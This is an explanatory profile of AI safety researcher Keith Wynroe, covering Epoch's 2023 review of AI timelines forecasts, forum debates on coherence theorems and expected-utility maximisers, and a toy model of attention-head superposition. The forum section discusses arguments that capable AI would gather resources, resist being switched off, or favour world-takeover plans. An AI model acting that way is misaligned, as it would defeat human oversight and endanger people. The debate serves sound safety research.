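# Keith Wynroe: from AI timelines research at Epoch to interpretability work at MATS

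## Career record and the 2023 Epoch review of AI timelines

Keith Wynroe researches AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Wynroe's published research started with forecasts of when AI might transform the economy, then moved to interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs from their internal workings. Wynroe has also argued in online forums about whether a very capable AI must behave as if it were maximising a single quantity.

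Wynroe's first dated piece of research is *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), which compares ten forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The review is dated 17 January 2023 and was published by Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning. Wynroe's project with Lauren Greenspan on a toy model of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) began in Neel Nanda's stream of a training programme then called SERI MATS. The write-up responds to work that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2023, so it came after the Epoch review, but no dates for Wynroe's time in Nanda's stream are available. In the winter of 2023–24 Wynroe worked in Lee Sharkey's stream of the programme, which produced *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary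 Learning*, a 2024 post on what determines which words an attention head takes information from.

The programme is now called MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It is currently a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, in which each fellow works on a project under a mentor and meets with them for at least an hour a week. A "stream" is a group of projects on one research agenda. The Winter 2024 cohort, apparently the one called Winter 2023-24 in the post on attention, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepted 72% of the Winter 2024 fellows who applied, but it is unknown whether Wynroe did.

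The career record shows little beyond Wynroe's authorship and participation in the programme. The Epoch review does not list Wynroe's job title or dates of employment, or specify who wrote which part. MATS's page on the winter cohort features papers by several fellows but mentions neither Wynroe nor the post from Sharkey's stream. There is no known research by Wynroe from after 2024, and no known public statement of where Wynroe works now.

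Jaime Sevilla, one of Wynroe's two co-authors on the review, is a co-founder and the chief executive of Epoch and has a background in mathematics and computer science, according to Epoch AI's profile page, *Jaime Sevilla*. The other co-author is David Atkinson, whose role at Epoch is unclear. A summary of the review on the discussion site LessWrong, *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), is credited to Jsevillamol, keith_wynroe and Atkinson. It is the only post on Atkinson's profile there, which has no biography.

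### What the review compared

When Epoch AI launched in 2022, it defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. By early 2023, many people had tried to predict the arrival of TAI or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Their methods differed widely, and newcomers had few ways to compare them. The review was meant to summarize the influential forecasts, express each as a probability distribution over years, and report how much Epoch's staff trusted each one.

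Epoch AI sorted the forecasts into five model-based and five judgment-based ones. Model-based forecasts come from explicit calculations. Judgment-based forecasts are the considered opinions of people or groups, who may have taken the models into account along with everything else they know. Inside-view models use detailed drivers of progress, such as computing power and better algorithms, while outside-view models use base rates and broad historical patterns.

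The model Epoch's staff trusted most was Ajeya Cotra's "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors", an inside-view model. Cotra started from the amount of computation nature needed to produce general intelligence, and asked when people could afford to train a machine with a comparable amount. Cotra used several estimates of nature's amount, called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. A much larger one is all the computation evolution performed to produce the human brain. Others start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. For anchors based on model size, Cotra also varied the "effective horizon", which the review roughly describes as how much thinking the model must do on each pass. The estimates run from about 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors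 to get a single distribution over the computation required.

The other half of the calculation projects how much computation will be available, based on three trends: algorithms need less computation for the same result, hardware prices are falling, and willingness to spend on training is growing. Together, the two halves give an 8% chance of TAI by 2030 and 47% by 2050, with a median of 2052.

Tom Davidson's "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines", the best-rated outside-view model, deliberately leaves out nearly all of that. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it since, and that it had not yet succeeded. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds given the record so far. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts that chance at 1/(*n* + 2).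 Before any trials the chance is therefore one half, which is absurd for AI research in its first year. Davidson generalised the rule so that the forecaster can choose the first-trial probability, *p*. In a simple version, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), which gives Laplace's rule when *p* is one half.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If each calendar year since 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, counts as one trial, then 64 trials had failed by 2020. Laplace's rule then implies a chance of about 20% that one of the next 16 years brings success. Setting *p* to one in 300 cuts that to about 4%. The start date and the definition of a trial also matter, since a trial could instead be a month of research or a researcher's year of work. Davidson examined how each choice changes the result, and also assigned weights to competing versions of the rule and updated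 them as failures accumulated. The review's figures for this model are 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100.

The remaining three models got little weight. The insights-based model estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes the rest will arrive at a steady rate. The modellers fitted that rate to discoveries since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, an older neural network design. The whole brain emulation model estimates when people will be able to simulate a human brain in detail. This requires enough hardware, enough money, and good enough scanning and neuroscience, so the model uses the date on which the last of these arrives. The phase-transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's work on past shifts to much faster modes of economic growth, and estimates how many more times the economy will double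 before the next such shift.

The judgment-based group begins with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies trends in AI. Of the 4,271 researchers invited, all of whom had published at two leading conferences, 738 responded. This 17% response rate could bias the results if people who expect AI soon are also more likely to answer. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, supplied an aggregate of 314 forecasters as of October 2022. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, supplied eight individual predictions. The last two forecasts came from Cotra, who had shortened the timelines in the original report two years after writing it, and Holden Karnofsky, who had drawn on several of the models above.

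| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Weight within its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **All models** | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
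| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **All judgments** | 57% | 2045 | |

### How the averages work

The weights come from eight members of Epoch's staff. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. They also estimated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Epoch scaled each person's numbers to add up to one and averaged them. The respondents are anonymous, so nobody outside Epoch can match a set of weights to Wynroe.

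Combining the forecasts required a complete curve for each, giving the probability of arrival by every year, but most sources had published only a few points. The review fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to whatever points each source gave. The results can look odd. Karnofsky had written that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The review fitted the last two numbers and ignored the first, and the resulting curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. The review acknowledges that this curve probably misses important parts of what Karnofsky believes. Some of the early dates in the review come from this curve fitting rather than from anyone's stated opinion.

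For the models, the review took a weighted linear average of the probabilities. The reasoning is that each model starts from different assumptions, so the overall chance of TAI is the sum, across the models, of the probability that a model's assumptions hold times the chance of TAI if they do. The staff weights serve as the probabilities of the assumptions. The sum works only if exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true, which is a strong assumption for five models that one group happened to select. The method gives about 29% for the 2050 column of the table. The published aggregate is 27%, probably because the review averaged the fitted curves and not the tabulated points.

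The judgments call for a different treatment, because each forecaster has already tried to take everything into account. Here the authors followed what they regard as best practice among forecasters and took the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 60% becomes 1.5. For 2050 the five probabilities are 40% (AI Impacts), 63% (Metaculus), 60% (Samotsvety), 60% (Cotra) and 44% (Karnofsky), which correspond to odds of 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

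0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 ≈ 1.34.

Odds of 1.34 mean a probability of 1.34/2.34, or about 57%, which matches the published figure. A plain weighted average of the same five probabilities also gives 57%. The choice of method hardly affects the result here because the forecasters broadly agree.

The choice of aggregation method matters more for the models than for the judgments. A geometric mean of odds would give the models about a 24% chance of TAI by 2050, against 29% for the linear average, although both methods give 51% for 2100. The weights matter even more. One of the eight staff members put 0.83 on biological anchors and another put 0.14. Using only the first person's weights, the models give about a 41% chance of TAI by 2050, and using only the second person's, they give about 16%. The same exercise on the judgments moves the answer only between 54%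 and 59%. The review advises taking the aggregates with "a large pinch of salt", and this caution is warranted for the models because their median of 2089 largely reflects how eight people divided their weight between Cotra's method and Davidson's.

Those eight people were also not quite as uniform as the review suggests. Its conclusion divides the team into those who weighted inside and outside views equally and those who preferred the inside view, but the respondent who gave biological anchors 0.14 put 0.79 on the three outside-view models together. The staff were also rating work by people with ties to Epoch. Cotra and Davidson both wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Epoch named at its launch as a close collaborator, though that is no reason to think the ratings insincere.

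The forecasts in the review do not all predict the same event. Samotsvety, for example, forecast a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must be indistinguishable from a highly able human with access to experts, while the brain emulation model does not forecast TAI itself. The review leaves out forecasts with little published explanation, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's, and influential work without an explicit forecast, such as David Roodman's on long-run economic growth. Its stated purpose is to describe the forecasts, not to evaluate them. According to the review, the weights do not necessarily reflect what the staff believed about timelines all things considered, so none of the dates is Wynroe's own forecast.

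### What readers made of it

Ten days after publication, Sevilla (2023) posted the highlights on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, under the title *Literature review of TAI timelines*. The reception was friendly. A commenter named Lizka, who selected the post for wider attention, praised the summaries and an interactive tool that lets readers set their own weights, but wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts are. The complaint is fair, because agreement between forecasts that share a model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Cotra's personal forecast uses the same model as the biological anchors report with revised inputs, and staff who trusted one tended to trust the other.

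The most substantial criticism, from Daniel_Eth, concerned the linear average. Brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI, so its success would add to the chances from machine learning. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already implicitly include brain emulation. That holds for Davidson's model, which makes no assumption about the route, but not for Cotra's, which is about training machine learning systems. If the two inside-view routes were fully independent, a 47% chance from one and a 25% chance from the other would make a 60% chance that at least one succeeds by 2050, whereas any average of the two must fall between 25% and 47%. Full independence is too strong an assumption, since the two technologies share hardware and compete for funding. Still, the review itself suggests treating brain emulation as something like a latest date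 in case other methods stall, which a weighted average cannot express.

Ozzie Gooen asked whether financial markets could supply a forecast. Sevilla answered that getting a full distribution from interest rates would require assumptions about, for example, economic growth after TAI, and knew of nobody who had done it. Vasco Grilo noted that the two aggregate medians, 2089 and 2045, are 44 years apart and asked how much weight to give each group. The thread contains no reply, but the review suggests one. It treats the models as roughly a starting point for belief and the judgments as belief after further evidence. On that reading, the judgments already include whatever the forecasters took from the models, so averaging the two would count the models twice.

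### Later forecasts

"AI 2027", a prominent scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Kokotajlo, places superintelligence at the end of 2027, near the early end of the 2023 review's range. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The review's aggregate probabilities of TAI by 2030, two years later, were 25% for the judgments and 8% for the models, and the highest of the ten for that year, from Metaculus, was 29%. The comparison is loose, since a scenario describes one possible course of events without giving its probability, and superintelligence is not the same as a transformed economy. But the scenario depends heavily on AI accelerating AI research. Davidson's model cannot account for evidence of such an acceleration, because before success it registers only more effort and more failed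 trials, and the three outside-view models together held 47% of the weight in the 2023 average.

Epoch AI revised the review once, to include newer Samotsvety forecasts with markedly shorter timelines. It attributed much of that change to the forecasters' move from outside-view to inside-view models. It also hoped to update the review again as significant new forecasts appeared, but there is no sign that it did. Epoch AI's list of Sevilla's work from January 2025 to May 2026 includes a model of the economics of automation and a podcast with Yafah Edelman on AI progress until 2040, but no new edition of the review.

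## Forum arguments about utility maximisation and AI risk

Wynroe has also argued on LessWrong and the EA Forum about how a very capable AI would behave. Most of these arguments concern expected-utility maximisers. An agent is one if somebody could assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The agent need not calculate utilities or averages itself, as long as its choices fit this pattern.

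The pattern matters in AI safety because of the coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent whose choices don't fit the pattern will, in some situation, leave itself worse off by its own standards. A sufficiently advanced AI would not do that, so it will be an expected-utility maximiser, and such agents tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. Katja Grace defended a version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), against the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had rejected it.

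### Thornley's case

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step in a post of 20 February 2023, *There are no coherence theorems*. The best-known theorem people cite for that step is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Under that theorem, an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. The complete class theorem does cover agents that lose out by their own standards, but it assumes complete preferences.

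An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to choose something. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If so, they have a preferential gap, which makes their preferences incomplete.

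The standard attack on such preferences is a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it could have had. If A is the egg, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album, the agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either. Its preferences therefore allow it to trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had kept A. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album.

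Thornley also proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, which would rule out B, and C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw both options would never have turned A down.

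A commenter objected to the rule and described an agent that passes up X for a better gamble, loses, and is then offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it now has. The rule would require the agent to refuse, which would be silly. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has not resolved any uncertainty between the two choices.

Much of the criticism was about the title. On the EA Forum, Shah offered a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no cycle of switches can extract money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that preferences without cycles can still have gaps. Shah came to agree that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, which requires a proof that any agent that avoids such losses has a utility function. He still thought the definition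 "pretty weird", because nobody expects an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. His point about usage is fair, but the summaries leave out the assumption that is in dispute.

### Gaps without losses

Wynroe took Thornley's side in the LessWrong thread but agreed that the title was needlessly provocative. Their main opponent, a commenter called habryka, found completeness reasonable and thought Thornley was attacking a position that nobody held. Habryka argued that anyone can imagine a powerful AI that is perfectly rational except about one trivial matter that never comes up. Wynroe replied that somebody clever enough to make that matter come up could still exploit this AI, whereas Thornley's agent is not exploitable even in principle. The difference affects what people can predict, because a smart agent should at least hide or remove the obvious gaps in its preferences if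 gaps are always exploitable, but has no such reason if they are not.

Wynroe also asked why anyone should expect complete preferences, since they are a small subset of the possible rankings and humans may not have them. This argument is weaker, because a small subset can still be likely if something favours it. Another commenter suggested that maximisers might be a simple, natural subset of possible agents. Neither Wynroe nor the commenter offered evidence about trained systems.

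The most prominent critic in the thread was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He proposed swapping any two unranked goods in whichever direction completed a money pump, arguing that an agent with no preference would not object. But an agent following Thornley's rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent that did not lose out, and added that an agent also loses out when it passes up free money. Wynroe asked twice how the agent in Thornley's example loses out, but the thread contains no answer.

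Wynroe went further than Thornley and wondered whether money pumps even rule out circular preferences. An agent that pays to go round the circle is making a mistake only if it also minds paying to get nowhere, and it could drop that preference and keep the circular ones. The commenter eapi answered that the arguments are better understood as engineering, because an agent with circular preferences will not last long among adversaries. Wynroe accepted this for humans, who evolved among adversaries, but saw no similar pressure on AI.

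### Distant goals

The claim that every agent is a maximiser is easy to rescue by describing outcomes more finely, but Wynroe objected on the EA Forum that this removes nearly all its predictive content. For example, someone who picks the egg one day and the album another may prefer "the egg on a Tuesday when slightly hungry" to "the album on a Wednesday when full". If a utility function has to be that cumbersome, the sensible conclusion is that maximisation is a bad model of the agent. The arguments for catastrophe also need more than a description after the fact, because they assume that an AI will notice gaps in its preferences and remove them.

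John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a mathematical reply to this kind of criticism in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published on 2 August 2024. In Wentworth's model, the world moves from state to state in fixed steps, the agent's action settles the next state, and only the state at the final time has value. Write V(S, t) for the best final value the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

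V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t+1) among the states S′ it can reach next.

Suppose that from one state the agent moves to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state it does the reverse. If both moves are optimal, each is worth at least as much as the other, so A and B are worth the same. An agent whose inconsistencies link all the final states in this way is optimal only if every final state has equal value, so nothing it does matters. An example is an agent that always stays where it is in a world where it could go anywhere. The argument only works if rewards are restricted to final states, because if they could arrive at every step, any behaviour would be optimal for some set of rewards.

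Wynroe thought the theorem was correct but complained that it starts with utilities, when the hard part is deriving them from preferences. The complaint has some force, because Thornley's agent might choose the album over the cheaper egg if it has turned down the full egg, and the cheaper egg over the album if it has not. In Wentworth's model, those choices are optimal only if the album and the cheaper egg are worth the same. Yet the agent never ends up with something it likes less than an option it gave up. The theorem can show that an agent does not maximise final value without showing that the agent loses anything by its own standards.

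Their larger disagreement was about which goals an AI would have. Almost any agent can be represented as maximising something, and that alone is harmless. Wynroe asked for the argument behind the more frightening claim that a superintelligence will maximise something people recognise, such as money or energy. Wentworth's older answer was that developers will train AI to use such resources efficiently, because they care about them and can measure them. His newer answer doesn't depend on resources. It is that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over things far away in space or time. Wynroe agreed that long-range planners are more frightening, but saw a "huge step" from having sensible preferences about a resource to being an optimiser of it. Many incomplete rankings of outcomes would count as sensible preferences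 without making the system an optimiser.

Wynroe also argued that whether a system is an optimiser does not depend on the system alone. In earlier work, Wentworth had equated maximising utility with making the world describable in fewer bits under some code. But for any system, one can choose a code that gives its distant effects the shortest descriptions, and the system then counts as an optimiser of distant things. On this view, an AI is dangerous to the extent that the code that makes it an optimiser resembles the one people use.

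In a reply to Wynroe, the commenter dxu argued that the choice of code is less free than this suggests. One universal computer can imitate another by running a translation program of fixed length, so the shortest descriptions under two codes differ by at most a constant. Wynroe answered that a constant still allows "wildly different priors". The arithmetic supports this, since if each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, a 100-bit translation program can change that probability by a factor of about 10^30. dxu then raised an extreme case, arguing that a policy of following moral rules, rewritten as a goal about the whole history of the universe, might take around 2^(10^80) bits to describe, and that no physically possible code could make it short.

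Both points hold, but for different goals. dxu's point rules out codes that make a rule-follower look like a simple long-range optimiser, but it doesn't settle how to compare goals whose descriptions differ by a hundred bits. It also supports Wynroe's earlier argument, because describing an AI as a maximiser isn't useful if the description takes that many bits.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested starting from the plainer claim that systems that act on preferences about the distant future are frightening, and then discussing whether anyone will build them. Wynroe doubted that this narrows things much, because the path an agent takes usually leaves a trace in the final state. Another commenter gave the example that, in Wentworth's model, a coherent agent cannot strictly prefer prize room A after entering by the front door and prize room B after entering by the side door,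 unless the final state records which door it used.

Byrnes conceded that, given the laws of physics, a preference never to use one's little finger is technically equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. He thought this irrelevant in practice, because many courses of action lead to the same outcome, as far as anyone can measure. For example, an agent that cares only about the contents of a ledger in 2050 can do as it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. Byrnes's version is more useful to argue about because it depends on what developers build, but it doesn't answer Wynroe's objection that an agent can care about the future without maximising any particular feature of it.

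### From maximisers to catastrophe

Wynroe thinks an AI with incomplete preferences could still be dangerous, because it could prefer B to A when humans desperately want A. But he thinks the case for near-certain catastrophe depends heavily on the assumption that an AI will maximise utility. Without that assumption, nobody can predict that it will push very hard towards any one outcome.

The same assumption comes up in Wynroe's objection to an argument about plans, probably made in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The argument is that if someone drew a plan at random from those that would achieve a very ambitious goal, favouring simpler plans, it would most likely be lethal. Wynroe guessed that this relies on power-seizing plans being more likely to work, so that more variations of them succeed. But a detailed plan for taking over the world may also be more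 complicated. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, a takeover plan that is 20 bits longer than a modest one needs about a million successful variations to match it. Weighting plans by their chance of success would favour takeover, but that assumes the AI maximises its chance of success. An AI that accepts the first plan that seems good enough might choose differently, and Wynroe thinks its choice depends on the biases it picks up in training, which is an empirical question. His objection weakens the argument but doesn't show that the plans would be safe, since a sufficiently ambitious goal may have few modest solutions.

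### A predictor and a coin flip

Wynroe's own undated post, *You're not one you*, applies a similar suspicion to decision theory. In its example, a near-perfect predictor offers you a coin toss. You win $2 on heads if and only if the predictor expects that you would pay $1 on tails. The coin lands tails. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates it by what it is evidence for, both recommend keeping the dollar. Functional decision theory recommends the policy that does best before the toss, which is to pay, for an average gain of 50 cents. Its supporters cite that gain as evidence for the theory, which Wynroe calls circular. Wynroe argues that, for this purpose, the person before the toss and the person who sees tails are different agents who care about different futures, and the average gain belongs to the first. Evidential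 theorists' reasoning would also be circular if they judged the theories from the second agent's position. One commenter mentioned a related puzzle in which agents who take account of their counterfactual selves do better however the coin lands. That is a harder case for Wynroe, because the advantage does not depend on judging from before the toss.

### Who answers the critics

Wynroe's complaint that Yudkowsky had not dealt with Thornley's objection was part of a wider complaint about MIRI. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had written a long reply to Yudkowsky's case for doom, and according to Wynroe, Yudkowsky said it was too long to read. Wynroe also complained that Nate Soares of MIRI had written a post that misread Pope's side after only a skim. The post is probably *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, of 2 December 2023, in which Soares says he only skimmed the article.

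Wynroe was responding to a comment by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and had accused Pope and a collaborator, Nora Belrose, of dismissing critics with extreme confidence. Wynroe said many people would describe arguing with Yudkowsky in the same terms. Mowshowitz replied that he had spent hours on Pope's arguments, written a response longer than the original, and then gone through Pope's answer in detail. This defends Mowshowitz well, but Wynroe's comparison was specifically with Yudkowsky and Soares.

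Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that pessimists have spent a lot of time arguing with more optimistic researchers such as Paul Christiano. He was sympathetic to the view that they should engage more, but less sure that Pope's group was the best one to start with. Yudkowsky did engage in the Thornley thread, arguing over several comments, but he didn't answer Wynroe's question about the example.

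## The toy model of attention heads with Lauren Greenspan

In his earliest known interpretability project, Wynroe studied how two attention heads in a one-layer model share a task, and whether this makes it misleading to study either head alone.

### What an attention head does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token's position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

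Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split a head's work into two calculations. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head looks. It scores each token so far against the token at the current position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives it, the head adds

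Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j

to position i, where W_OV is a matrix that the model learns in training. The token at j is the source and the token at i is the destination. The destination affects the weights, but W_OV acts only on the source.

This causes a characteristic mistake. Suppose a one-layer model has to learn that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Researchers call such a pattern of source, destination and next token a skip-trigram. A single head that reads "keep" writes the same thing after "in" as after "at", so if it makes both correct phrases more likely, it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such mistakes in the heads of their one-layer models.

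Several heads together can get round the limit, which raises the question of whether heads use something like superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *d*, so a network can use these for the extra features. The features then interfere with each other somewhat, but this does little harm if they are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. If heads do something similar, a model could carry out more attention patterns than it has heads, and no single head would show any of them cleanly.

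### From name movers to a toy model

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described an apparent example. They trained small one-layer models on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. These skip-trigrams shared a source token but needed different outputs for different destinations, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. The researchers called them "OV-incoherent" because the OV circuit's output does not depend on the destination. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

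Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how two heads can handle many such skip-trigrams without error. The first head always reads the current token and raises the output that would be right if 0 had appeared earlier. The second head reads 0 if it is present and adds nothing. Otherwise, it reads the current token and subtracts what the first head added, so the output stays raised only when 0 is in the sequence. Anthropic's team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for this.

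In Neel Nanda's stream, Lauren Greenspan and Wynroe had started by studying "name mover" heads in a real language model. Researchers at Redwood Research had found these heads in a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and name movers copy that name to the end. Greenspan and Wynroe looked at combinations of these heads, but the task proved awkward because it looked like a single feature, though it was complicated enough to hide others.

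Greenspan and Wynroe built a toy model and described it in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. The post's exact date is uncertain, but they wrote it in response to Anthropic's July 2023 update, and Anthropic cited it in January 2024. Greenspan later worked at the research organisation PIBBSS and wrote a research agenda there on applying renormalization to interpretability. Renormalization is a physics technique for keeping only the details that matter at a given scale.

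### How two heads find a pair

Greenspan and Wynroe proposed the reverse of Anthropic's case. They fixed the destination token and made the correct output depend on two source tokens at once. They called this "OV-coherent" superposition, and expected models to spread the computation across heads because what a head should copy from one token depends on another token it isn't attending to.

Their inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. A signal sequence ends in 0, which prompts the model to answer, and contains exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice. The tokens from 5 to 11 are noise. The four signal tokens form ten unordered pairs, counting repeats, and each pair has its own arbitrary answer. For example, the answer for (1, 4) is 3. Other sequences contain only noise and have random answers, so the model can learn nothing from them.

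The main model's only processing layer consists of two attention heads. Each head has a head dimension of 5, so it can carry five values from one position to another. The model solves the task perfectly.

Each head learned a strict order among the signals and attends only to the highest-ranked one present. Head 0 has the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 has the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2. When two different signals are present, each head attends to a different one, so the model never misses either.

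On the input "3 … 4 0", head 0 attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so the pair cannot be (2, 3), and the head raises the answers for (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head 1 attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and raises the answers for (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4), so (3, 4) is the only pair whose answer both heads raise.

When the two signals differ, the heads would find the right pair even without ruling anything out, because only one pair contains both. The reversed orders matter more when a signal repeats. On "3 … 3 0" both heads read 3, and if each raised every pair containing a 3, four answers would tie. But head 0 rules out 2, and head 1 rules out 1 and 4, so (3, 3) is the only answer that both raise. Any other signal comes before the repeated one in exactly one of the two orders, so one head always rules it out.

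The trained weights are less tidy than this description, and they give some answers small boosts that are not part of the scheme. Models with a head dimension below 3 sometimes used a different method, "split attention", in which both heads attend to the same tokens to different degrees. Greenspan and Wynroe found this much harder to interpret. They also did not test how the results change when signals become rarer or more important, which is a serious gap because superposition depends on sparsity.

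### Chan's objection

Greenspan and Wynroe were surprised that one head could also solve the task if its head dimension was at least 4. Lawrence Chan explained in a comment how one head could do this, and argued that the model was therefore not an example of superposition in the strict sense.

Chan's single head attends equally to both signals. For each signal it reads, its OV circuit adds these scores to the ten possible pairs:

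| Signal | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 1,4 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

On "3 … 4 0", the last two rows add up to 4 for (3, 4), 3 for (3, 3) and (4, 4), and at most 2 for anything else. On "3 … 3 0", the third row counts twice, which gives 6 for (3, 3) and 4 for the other pairs containing a 3. Equal attention averages the rows rather than adding them, but that only halves every number. The repeated pairs need a score between 2 and 4, because at 2 a repeated signal would tie with the mixed pairs, and at 4 a mixed pair would tie with the repeated ones. No row is a combination of the others, so a head needs four dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

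The reason Greenspan and Wynroe gave for expecting superposition does not apply to this solution. Each signal adds the same scores regardless of the other signal, so what the head copies from one token does not have to depend on another token.

Chan also objected to how they used the word. They had counted ten patterns against two heads, but the same task needs only the 16 non-zero entries in one small table. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, the observation that one component responds to several unrelated things. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation of the network's activations can separate them all. Polysemanticity can have simpler causes. A network can multiply two numbers, for instance, by using the identity

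xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

The network's neurons then respond to mixtures of x and y, which looks confusing if you examine one neuron at a time, but there are only two quantities to separate. Chan took Anthropic's example as a warning that a computation can look like superposition just because researchers don't yet understand it.

Chan was less convincing on why the trained model uses two heads with opposite orders. In the comment, Chan attributes this partly to the small head dimension, which would make each head's table inexact, so the two heads would cancel each other's errors. But Chan's table needs only four dimensions, and the heads in the main model have five.

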